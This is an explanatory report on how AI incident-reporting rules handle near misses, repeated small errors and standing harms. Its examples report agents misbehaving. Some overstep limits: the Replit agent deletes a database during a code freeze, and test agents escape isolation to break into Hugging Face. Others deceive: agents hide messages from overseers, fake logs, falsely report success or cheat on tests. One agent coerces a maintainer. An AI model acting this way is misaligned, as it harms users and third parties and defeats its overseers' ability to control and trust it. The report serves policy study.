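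Reporting a near miss under NIS2 is voluntary. Article 30, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets companies report near misses to national cybersecurity teams or authorities, whether or not the directive covers them. Authorities may deal with mandatory notifications first, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information*.

### The case for counting near misses

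The argument for collecting near misses is that they are more common than accidents, have the same causes and cost less to learn from.

There is fairly good evidence that near misses are more common than harmful events. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures depend on what hospital staff choose to report, and some of the harmless incidents may have reached the patient rather than being caught first. The ratio for agents could be very different, particularly if every blocked action counts as a near miss.

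If near misses are common, an authority that collects reports of them can spot a fault sooner. Suppose each of the building firm's wrong payments has a one in fifty chance of getting past every obstacle and causing a loss. The chance that all of the first 30 are stopped is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. An authority that heard only about losses would more likely than not still be unaware of the fault after 30 mistakes.

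It is less certain that near misses and accidents have the same causes. People usually trace the idea to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and wrote in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, and many have concluded that preventing the no-injury accidents at the bottom will also prevent the major injuries at the top. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. But both can also fall because a company has improved its management generally.

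Heinrich's critics have been unable to find the records behind the figures, and they point out that the ratio varies between kinds of accident. Their more serious objection is that frequent small accidents often have different causes from rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery after workers overfilled a distillation tower. BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, but preventing slips and cut hands doesn't stop workers from overfilling a tower.

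This is a good reason not to treat every small error as a warning of a large one. An agent's spelling mistakes probably reveal little about whether it will delete a database. The objection is weaker for near misses in the strict sense. The payment to the closed account had the same causes as a real loss would have had, up to the moment the bank returned the money.

Errors that a safeguard reliably stops are a less clear case. If a safeguard blocks every payment above €10,000, the firm's records will be full of refused payments, but its losses will come from payments below the limit. Some of those losses may have the same cause as the refused payments, while others may come from a fraudster who knows the limit and asks for €9,900. A firm that studies only the refused payments may therefore learn little about how it loses money.

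The argument that near misses and accidents share causes may fit agents better than factory workers, because one fault can affect every copy of an agent. If a clerk at one firm notices that an agent is confused, the same confusion could cost another firm €18,000 that afternoon.

Near misses should also be easier to learn from, because there is no victim to compensate and people have less reason to hide what happened. The evidence may be more complete too, since an agent stopped before it deletes a server won't have deleted the logs on it. But people can learn very little from a count of near misses alone. Wei and Heim say reports need enough supplementary information, such as details about the user and how the user and system interacted, and someone has to collect it.

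Some near misses will leave no record unless a person makes one. Payment software can log each refusal automatically, but a clerk may cancel an order without reporting the error. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

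### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best-known collection of near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes and hazards. For instance, a pilot might report that the crew misheard an instruction and climbed to the wrong altitude when no other aircraft was nearby.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on trust, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, had NASA run it. NASA has no power to punish airlines or pilots. It removes details that could identify the person reporting, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it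 some other way.

According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some containing information not available elsewhere. They attribute its success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs. People choose whether to report, and the protection from penalties gives pilots a particular reason to report their own violations. If reports about a confusing runway sign double in a year, the sign may have become harder to read, or a pilots' magazine may have published an article about it.

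As in aviation, an AI authority couldn't tell from the number of near-miss reports which agent was more dangerous. If it received 500 reports about one agent and five about another, the first might have a hundred times as many users, or a provider that encourages people to report. The authority could still read the 500 reports and discover an unnoticed fault, which is the main purpose of aviation's reporting system.

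Aviation uses both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

The protections would need to change for reports about AI agents. Pilots who report an error often made it themselves and could lose their licence. The clerk at the building firm made no error, so a regulator's promise of leniency would mean little to her. She is more likely to worry about her employer, which may worry about its customers. An AI provider might fear giving information to competitors. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily take part, and a similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies.

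### Too many reports, vague rules and legal risk

The most obvious objection to collecting near misses is their number. If a million people use an agent and each runs into one of its limits once a month, about 33,000 actions will be blocked each day. No authority could read reports on all of them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even inside companies, staff have to check large numbers of automated alerts, and that this burden may grow as the systems do.

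A rule can greatly reduce the number of near-miss reports by considering how bad the harm would have been. Medical device manufacturers don't have to report every malfunction, only those that might have led to death or another serious outcome. Companies could also combine identical near misses in one report. Making reports voluntary reduces the number further, but NIS2 lets authorities handle mandatory notifications first. If they do, a useful warning might go unread until they have worked through a month's worth of mandatory notifications.

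Near misses are also hard to define, because someone has to judge what would have happened. Companies can exploit this ambiguity. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers responded to unclear rules on handing over documents about safety defects. Some denied that there were defects or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problems.

However, the but-for test requires a similar judgment even when harm has occurred, and medical device law already has a mandatory rule that uses the words "might have led". Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by giving examples and specifying which safeguards count as normal operation. The clerk's cancelled payment would be a good example, because reasonable people could classify it either way.

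The third objection is that a near-miss report could become evidence against the company that files it. Suppose an agent's provider reports 50 wrong payments that its customers caught, and the 51st bankrupts a small firm. The firm's lawyers would want the 50 reports as evidence that the provider knew about the fault. A cautious company might therefore decide not to look for near misses.

According to Wei and Heim, experts agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished, because no harm has occurred. NIS2 offers more limited protection. A voluntary notification places no additional obligations on the company that makes it, according to *NIS2 Directive Art.30*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, but this doesn't amount to immunity from lawsuits. Broader immunity would encourage reports but could also protect a company that kept selling an agent it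 knew to be faulty. One compromise would protect the report itself but still let lawyers obtain the company's underlying records in the usual way.

All three objections apply more strongly to a mandatory duty than to a voluntary one. The evidence for counting near misses mostly shows that people can learn from them, and companies and authorities can do that without a legal duty to report every case. But a voluntary system may miss the companies with the most to hide.

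### Listing dangers that can't wait for harm

A narrower approach is to require reports of a few dangerous events before they cause harm. Governments already do something similar for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must always notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, a new type of human influenza, or polio caused by the wild virus.

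Reporting a case of smallpox isn't exactly like reporting an AI near miss, because the person with smallpox has already been harmed. But the duty to report applies before there is an epidemic, and the country doesn't have to wait for a particular number of deaths or prove that the disease will spread.

Gomez and colleagues propose an equivalent list for AI with three entries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the theft or escape of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control over a model. They argue that three conditions together justify reporting before harm:

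- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that results.

The last condition is particularly relevant to AI providers. A provider may see in its logs that a model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent, but it won't see what that person does next. The police might find that person's laboratory without learning that a model had helped. If the provider has to wait for evidence of harm, it may never report the conversation.

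The second condition is harder to meet. Most people who ask about nerve agents will never make one, so severe harm may be unlikely after any particular conversation. The same could be true after a theft of weights. It would make more sense to consider the probability of harm together with its severity, so that a small chance of mass death could justify a report. Otherwise the conditions could exclude some of the events they are meant to cover.

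A list for AI would also be harder to apply than the one for diseases. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but there is no comparable test for whether a developer has lost control of an agent. It can even be unclear whether AI was involved at all. When Gomez and colleagues applied their framework to an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, they discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI had helped, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Their framework requires evidence of AI involvement before an incident is checked against the list.

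Gomez and colleagues consider California's deception trigger the only reporting trigger in current AI law that can apply before harm occurs. New York's original law had more such triggers, and DORA's rule on malicious access comes close to being one.

After a near miss, the immediate danger is usually over, and an authority can take its time to learn from what happened. Pre-harm triggers, such as the theft of a model's weights, are more urgent because the harm could still happen, and an early report gives the authority a chance to act. A short list of these triggers would produce few reports and leave less room for argument, but it would miss most of the everyday failures that agents' users could learn from, including all three of the building firm's wrong payments.

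## How to count repeated small errors

Everyday failures matter more when an agent repeats them. Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 50,000 refunds a week and sends 10 of them, worth €40 each, to the wrong customer. The retailer still has to pay the right customers and rarely gets the first payments back. The agent is right 99.98% of the time, and its errors cost €400 a week, or €20,800 a year. A manager could reasonably accept that loss.

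If 200 retailers of this size use the same agent, it makes 104,000 errors a year, which cost them €4.16 million in total. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York don't require anyone to report any of these errors, because paying refunds isn't a high-risk use and losing €40 isn't serious harm. Adding the errors together might make them reportable, but someone would first have to decide which errors to count together.

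### What counts as one incident

The same errors can make one incident or 104,000, depending on the unit.

| Unit | Incidents in a year | Loss per incident | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (a single refund) | 104,000 | €40 | The retailer, if it notices the error |
| One user (a customer) | Slightly fewer than 104,000 | €40, or more for anyone affected twice | The retailer |
| One deployment | 200 | €20,800 | The retailer |
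| One model version, if the provider replaces it every quarter | 4 | €1.04 million | The provider, with figures from the retailers |
| One root cause, if all the errors share it | 1 | €4.16 million | The provider, after an investigation |

Counting runs or customers shows who is owed money, but would give an authority more reports than it could read. Counting deployments is convenient because each retailer can report on its own, but severity then depends on how the market is divided. If one retailer processed all the refunds, the same errors would count as a single €4.16 million incident.

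Providers, at least, can easily tell model versions apart, but a fault often survives an update. A provider that started a new error count with each version could keep every total low by releasing updates often.

Counting by root cause is the most useful method for prevention, because fixing the cause stops all the errors it produces. But nobody knows the cause on the day the errors happen. Engineers might discover months later that the agent confused customers with similar names in 60% of the wrong refunds and that a confusing order form caused the rest, which would make two incidents. A cause that is too broad, such as "the model sometimes makes mistakes", would combine every error the agent has ever made into one incident. A sensible test is whether a single repair would have prevented all the errors in the group.

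It can also be hard to tell when a repeated failure began or ended. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm stopped, since some of the children went into foster care. The editors describe a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating each family's case as a separate incident.

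### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The database's category for repeats, the variant, began as a way to save editors' time. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) discussed facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. If every misidentification came to light, editors indexing each one by hand would soon fall behind, so the authors proposed making the first an incident and the later ones variants of it.

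Each variant gets the incident's number plus a suffix. If the first misdirected refund were AIID:2000, the others could be numbered AIID:2000.1 to AIID:2000.103999. The letters identify the database, so a national collection could use the same system without confusion.

The 2022 definition required a variant to have the same causes as the original incident. Atherton and McGregor now ask only for "substantially similar" causes, which is more realistic for editors who work from news reports. Paeth and colleagues mention crashes involving the same models of self-driving vehicle, where the reports often lacked technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. Editors then can't tell whether a crash repeats an earlier fault or involves a new one.

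Software may be able to do some of the matching. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) sets out the task of automatically linking each new report to similar incidents already in the database.

According to the AI Incident Database, one purpose of variants is to build large datasets of inputs that led to harm, which developers can use in safety tests. A few hundred misdirected refunds would probably be enough for that. But as with aviation's voluntary reports, the number of variants is a poor measure of how often a fault occurs. It also has no legal effect, so the hundredth variant of a €40 error is treated as just another €40 error.

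### Telling a bad week from a faulty update

Even if nothing about the refund agent changes, its weekly error count will vary by chance. If the retailer averages 10 errors a week, it might see 7 one week and 13 the next. To avoid investigating every fluctuation, the retailer needs to know how high the count is likely to go by chance alone.

If errors occur independently and at a constant average rate, the weekly total follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m errors, the probability of exactly k errors is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For an average of 10, the probabilities for k = 19 and above add up to about 0.7%. A retailer that investigates whenever it sees 19 or more errors in a week will have a false alarm about once every 2.7 years.

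The alarm rule performs well for one that anyone could run in a spreadsheet. If an update doubles the true rate to 20 errors a week, the chance of seeing at least 19 and triggering the alarm is about 62% in any given week. The chance of no alarm for two weeks in a row is about 15%.

A smaller change is much harder to see from one retailer's figures. The provider could detect it easily, if the retailers shared their counts:

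| Who counts | Normal errors per week | Alarm set at | False alarm in a given week | Alarm if the rate rises 10% | Alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retailer | 10 | 19 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 62% |
| The provider, for all 200 retailers | 2,000 | 2,111 | 0.7% | 97% | Almost certain |

Pooling also reduces false alarms. If each of the 200 retailers ran its own alarm and reported the results to an authority, the authority would receive about 75 reports a year even if the agent never got worse.

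The calculation fails if one error makes another more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which found that agents that read each other's work can pick up bad habits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Those agents cheated to pass an automated check, and refund errors may not spread the same way. But if every wrong refund led to exactly one more, a retailer with the same average of 10 errors a week would see 19 or more in about 3% of weeks. That is over four times as often as the simple calculation predicts, so the alarm would need a higher setting.

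A more basic limitation is that this kind of alarm detects only changes in the error rate. If the agent makes 10 errors a week for a year, the retailers lose €4.16 million and the alarm might never go off except by chance.

### DORA's rule for recurring incidents

EU financial law has a way to catch a steady flow of small failures. Under the European Commission's rules for DORA, a financial company must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

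- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Companies have to check for recurring incidents every month, though microenterprises and some other small financial companies are exempt. The Commission requires this because repeated incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a company manages incidents and risks, even if none of them is major. Under the European Union's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), a company that has to report recurring incidents provides the information in aggregated form, so it doesn't have to file a report for each one.

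Because the rule says "apparent", a company can't put off combining incidents until it has finished its investigation. It is less clear how alike the causes must be. The rule requires the same apparent root cause, but the recital that explains it refers to a "similar" one. A company could argue that similar names and a confusing order form are different causes, and under the rule's wording it would probably be right.

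Suppose the agent that makes 10 wrong refunds a week worked for a payment company instead of a retailer. Over six months it would make 260 errors and lose €10,400, about a tenth of DORA's €100,000 threshold for economic impact. But incidents that affect an authorised payment service need to meet only two of DORA's six thresholds, and some don't depend on the amount lost. Repeated complaints from different clients meet one, and an impact in at least two member states can meet another. A company with customers in Ireland and France might therefore have to report €10,400 of wrong refunds as a major incident.

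For a company with customers only in Ireland, the answer could depend on duration. An incident meets the duration threshold if it lasts more than 24 hours, but the Commission doesn't explain how to measure the duration of 260 brief errors spread over half a year. Counting from the first error to the last would make almost any recurring incident long enough to meet the threshold.

A similar rule applies to some digital companies under NIS2. The European Union's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) has the same six-month period and test for the cause, but the incidents must together meet the criterion for financial loss. Complaints and foreign customers don't count toward that criterion, so repeated small errors are less likely to qualify.

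Neither rule would produce the €4.16 million figure. Each company adds up only its own incidents, so 200 payment companies would make 200 separate assessments and might all conclude they had nothing to report. The agent's provider is better placed to see the pattern, but it usually isn't a financial company and has no duty under DORA to add up the incidents.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

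Medical device law can require manufacturers to report a rise in minor events. Suppose an infusion pump's low-battery alarm sometimes sounds a few minutes late. Nurses notice in time and nobody is hurt, so a single late alarm may not be serious enough to report. But if late alarms become much more common, the manufacturer may have to report the increase.

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects. The requirement applies only if these events could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and have led or could lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety. A rise in scratched pump casings would therefore not require a report. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025)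 repeats these conditions.

The manufacturer compares the number of incidents over a specific period with the expected number stated in the device's technical documentation and product information. It chooses the statistical method, such as the Poisson alarm, and the length of the observation period, and sets out both in its plan for monitoring the device after sale.

The version of this duty for laboratory tests is closer to the AI case. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* explains that makers of these tests must report significant increases in expected erroneous results. Doctors accept that a blood test is occasionally wrong, just as the retailer accepts that its agent occasionally pays the wrong customer. The manufacturer reports errors only when they become more frequent or more severe than it said they would be.

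Authorities can make their own assessment of a manufacturer's trend report and order measures to protect patients. They must share the results with the European Commission and with authorities in other countries. If a manufacturer says an event belongs in trend reporting because it wasn't serious, the authority can disagree and demand a full incident report under the same EU regulation.

DORA's rule and trend reporting cover different failures. If the refund agent keeps making 10 errors a week, no trend report is due, because that is the expected rate, but under DORA the errors can add up to a reportable incident. If an update doubles the errors, a trend report could be due within weeks, long before the losses are large. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 has an equivalent of either rule.

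### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrowed DORA's idea of combining incidents for a framework they published in 2026. It sorts AI incidents by the international response they need: "escalate" if countries should coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if neither is necessary. The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

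1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No existing exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The incident is on a short list of dangers, such as an escape of model weights, that justify escalation before any harm.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones in a set period, in which case the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm has occurred in a recognised category, at Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
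6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

Gomez and colleagues then took ten real incidents through these steps and asked what the framework would have recommended:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
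| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots | Escalate |
| A Russian military intelligence agency funded influence campaigns that used generative AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
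| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the espionage. Grouping mattered most for the Grok images and the chatbot conversations, because a single image or conversation would have fallen below the severity threshold. The fourth criterion let the assessors consider repeated cases together.

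Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents, based on this exercise and a comparison with current law. Laws often require confirmed harm, even when the developer can see only the danger. They assess incidents one at a time, so small harms are never counted together. Some use legal concepts that a developer can't test against its own data, such as an infringement of fundamental rights. They also require a discrete event, though some harm is continuous.

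The case for the second pattern is strong, and the refund example supports it. The test is weaker evidence. Gomez and colleagues applied only their own framework to the ten incidents, so their criticism of the AI Act and SB 53 rests mainly on reading those laws. They also chose the incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently.

The framework escalates an incident on grounds of severity only at Level 4 or above. Gomez and colleagues rate the Grok images Level 4 or 5 in aggregate, but they also say that neither the images nor the chatbot conversations reached Level 4 in any single category on the quantified scale. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate seems to reflect a judgement, shared by many regulators, that the harm was obviously severe.

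### Harm with no single event to report

The Grok images were at least separate events. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 an hour, and each image had a victim, a time of creation and a file that someone could find. An authority could in principle count them and combine them by cause, as with the refunds.

The harm from chatbots is harder to divide into separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the damage may not have come from any particular conversation. The but-for test can't resolve this, because it is usually impossible to tell whether a person would have been better off without a given conversation.

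Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning continuing low-level harm to many people with no clear beginning or end. Reporting rules written for events handle it badly. If the harm counts as an incident, the company has to keep reporting it permanently, and the authority learns nothing from the reports. If it doesn't count, the authority never hears about harm to half a million people.

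Their solution is a tolerance, an agreed level of error or harm above which a company must report the rate. Large banks already monitor card fraud this way. They lose some money to it every day and escalate the problem when losses exceed a set level. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three steps, in this order:

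1. Agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies describe the same thing.
2. Measure the harm continuously, because companies now publish only occasional studies.
3. Set the levels or changes that require a report, such as a sudden spike or a sustained increase.

The order matters because companies currently measure different things. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for "disempowerment potential" and found a severe form in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two categories overlap, but nobody can add the counts together or use them to tell which company's users are worse off.

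Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, rather than its presence. That is right for detecting new faults, but monitoring only changes would be a mistake. If 0.07% of users are at risk every week for five years, there has been no abnormal change, even if the number of users doubles and the number of people at risk doubles with it. Their third step also allows for fixed thresholds, which seem at least as important as detecting changes.

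If an authority set a tolerance of 1 wrong refund in 10,000, the refund agent's rate of 2 in 10,000 would exceed it from the start. The provider would report a single rate, and the authority could decide whether €4.16 million a year was acceptable.

### Why cheating needs a rate

Agents misbehave in some ways so often in tests that a report of one case would be almost meaningless. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs.

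*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the other extreme, at 62.8%. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Hardly any of the reporting rules would apply to that deletion outside a test, since the team could probably recreate the file in an afternoon. Even if every provider had to report its first such case, the authority would receive one similar report about each model. It couldn't tell from these reports that one model cheats in about 0.8% of runs and another in more than half. If providers had to report every case instead, a model that cheats in 0.8% of a million daily runs would generate 8,000 reports a day.

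A rate avoids both problems, but these rates are quite uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario only five times. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1%. If a regulator set a tolerance of 5%, this test couldn't show whether the model was within it. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

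The scenarios are also not a sample of ordinary work, so measuring rates in real use requires examining real sessions. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. At that rate, false claims that the code works are a systematic problem with the product, even if each one is only a minor complaint for the user who receives it.

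### Who sets the baseline and who sees the total

Most of these methods depend on a baseline, and the company usually sets it. Suppose the refund agent makes 10 errors a week at each retailer, but its provider declares an expected rate of 20. An alarm based on the declared rate, with a similarly low risk of false alarms, would go off at 32 errors. If an update doubled the true rate to 20, this alarm would go off in fewer than 1% of weeks.

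A company could also update the baseline so often that it never sees a problem. If errors rise by 10% every quarter and a retailer compares each quarter only with the one before, each increase may look like chance, even though the rate more than doubles in two years. Medical device manufacturers also choose their own methods, but they must write down the expected frequency in advance, and authorities can check it. Publishing the expected frequency would somewhat discourage providers from declaring a very high error rate to avoid reports, because customers would see it too.

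Another objection is that nobody may know the denominator, the number of runs in which an error could have occurred. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classifies about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified user reports, and there is no count of the sessions that went well, so the 3.4% can't show how likely an agent is to cause severe harm.

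Even with a denominator, the rate depends on what people count and how thoroughly they search. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The audits covered different models, so the figures can't be compared directly. NIST warns that its detection tool may have missed some cases.

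The retailer also knows how many refunds it paid, but learns of a wrong one mainly when a customer complains. It might see 10 errors a week when there are 30. If it makes complaining easier, the count will rise and the alarm may go off, even though the agent hasn't changed. A rule based on error rates can therefore penalise the companies that look hardest for errors, unless the authority also specifies how to look.

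The hardest objection concerns causes that rival companies share. Suppose the 200 retailers instead buy their agents from four competing providers, all of which built on the same model. The model mixes up customers with similar names. Each provider sees about 500 errors a week and may assume its own software is at fault. The model's developer can see the text going in and out, but it doesn't know which refunds went to the wrong person. The AI Act's provision on widespread infringements doesn't help, because the Commission applies it only to events that are already serious.

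To find the common cause, the four providers would have to share their figures with each other or with an authority. They may not want to, since error rates are commercially sensitive. Gomez and colleagues think companies could share such data if they anonymised it appropriately, but point out that data from AI companies isn't always enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in their test, and the developers' records would not have revealed the pattern even if pooled.

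## Real agent failures tested against the definitions

Five failures between July 2025 and July 2026 show how the definitions apply to real agents. One agent deleted a customer's database, and another published an attack on a person. The other three happened while AI companies or a government institute were testing models. Some of the rules had not taken effect at the time, so this section covers both what the law required then and what it would require in December 2026.

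No provider would have to report any of these five failures under Article 73, even after December 2027, because neither writing code nor testing a model's hacking skills is on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

### The Replit agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from written instructions, deleted a live database. The agent's user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

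This was an AI incident under the OECD's definition because a customer lost data, if only temporarily. *The Agent Incident Registry* also codes it as realised harm. The previous month, researchers had shown that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Nobody documented any harm to a customer, so that event was a hazard under the OECD's definition, and the registry records it only as a demonstrated capability.

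No AI law required anyone to report the deletion. The EU's duty for model providers began a few weeks later, on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If the same thing happened now, the provider of the model inside the agent would have to report it under the EU duty only if losing a database for a short time counted as serious harm to property. That seems unlikely, though the European Commission hasn't explained how to value data. California still wouldn't require a report, because nobody was injured, the loss was far below $1 billion, and the agent misled its user, not the developer of its model.

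The deletion became public because Lemkin wrote about it. There is no public sign that anyone reported it to an authority. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 describe failures of this kind, with no attacker involved, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The registry covers only events that somebody disclosed, so these figures can't show how often agents fail.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

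In 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and published a personal attack, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1373.

The attack was probably an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which covers violations of human rights and harm to mental health but doesn't mention reputation. A published attack on a named person can violate their rights or harm their mental health. If the maintainer suffered neither, the event was still a hazard, because a similar attack could plausibly harm somebody else.

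The EU's duty on model providers can't be assigned to any company because nobody has identified the model. Gomez and colleagues list both the model and the agent's operator as unknown. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that works with models from different companies, so knowing the framework doesn't identify the model. Under the Code of Practice, a reporting deadline starts only when a provider learns that its model was involved. Even a known provider would have to report the attack only if the attack had seriously harmed the maintainer's health or breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

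California wouldn't require a report either. Loss of control counts there only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no evidence that the agent deceived the developer of its model.

Gomez and colleagues included the case in the loss-of-control part of their exercise, but their framework produced only an alert. This is a little surprising, because they list a developer's loss of control among the dangers that justify escalation before any harm occurs. The reason may be that an assessor can hardly establish that a developer lost control of an agent without knowing who the developer is. No authority is publicly known to have received a report.

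### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents in the test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents bypassed that isolation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

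The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face noticed it first, stopped it and told law enforcement. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without yet knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it connected this to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

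OpenAI could have acted earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations after another alert on 5 July and resumed them on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began.

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The event is an AI incident under the OECD's definition because it harmed the property of a company that had nothing to do with the test.

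Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion under the EU's Code of Practice, which it has signed, depends on how one reads the five-day rule. None of the four harms in Article 3(49) clearly occurred, but breaking into another company's production systems is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. On the broader reading of the Code, OpenAI had to report the intrusion within five days of 20 July, when it linked the intrusion to its models.

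In California only the deception trigger could apply, because the other three require a scale or kind of harm that didn't occur. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each phrase of that trigger and found each one uncertain. They wrote in July, when the public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That makes it much easier to argue that they deceived their developer.

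The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far from the disasters the law is meant to address. The opposing argument is that some 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, which is at least some evidence of how a much worse one might begin. The law doesn't specify how strong the connection must be, so a developer could defend either answer. The same uncertainty exists in New York and in Illinois, which Arnold and Llerena note also uses California's definition.

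### What the authorities said

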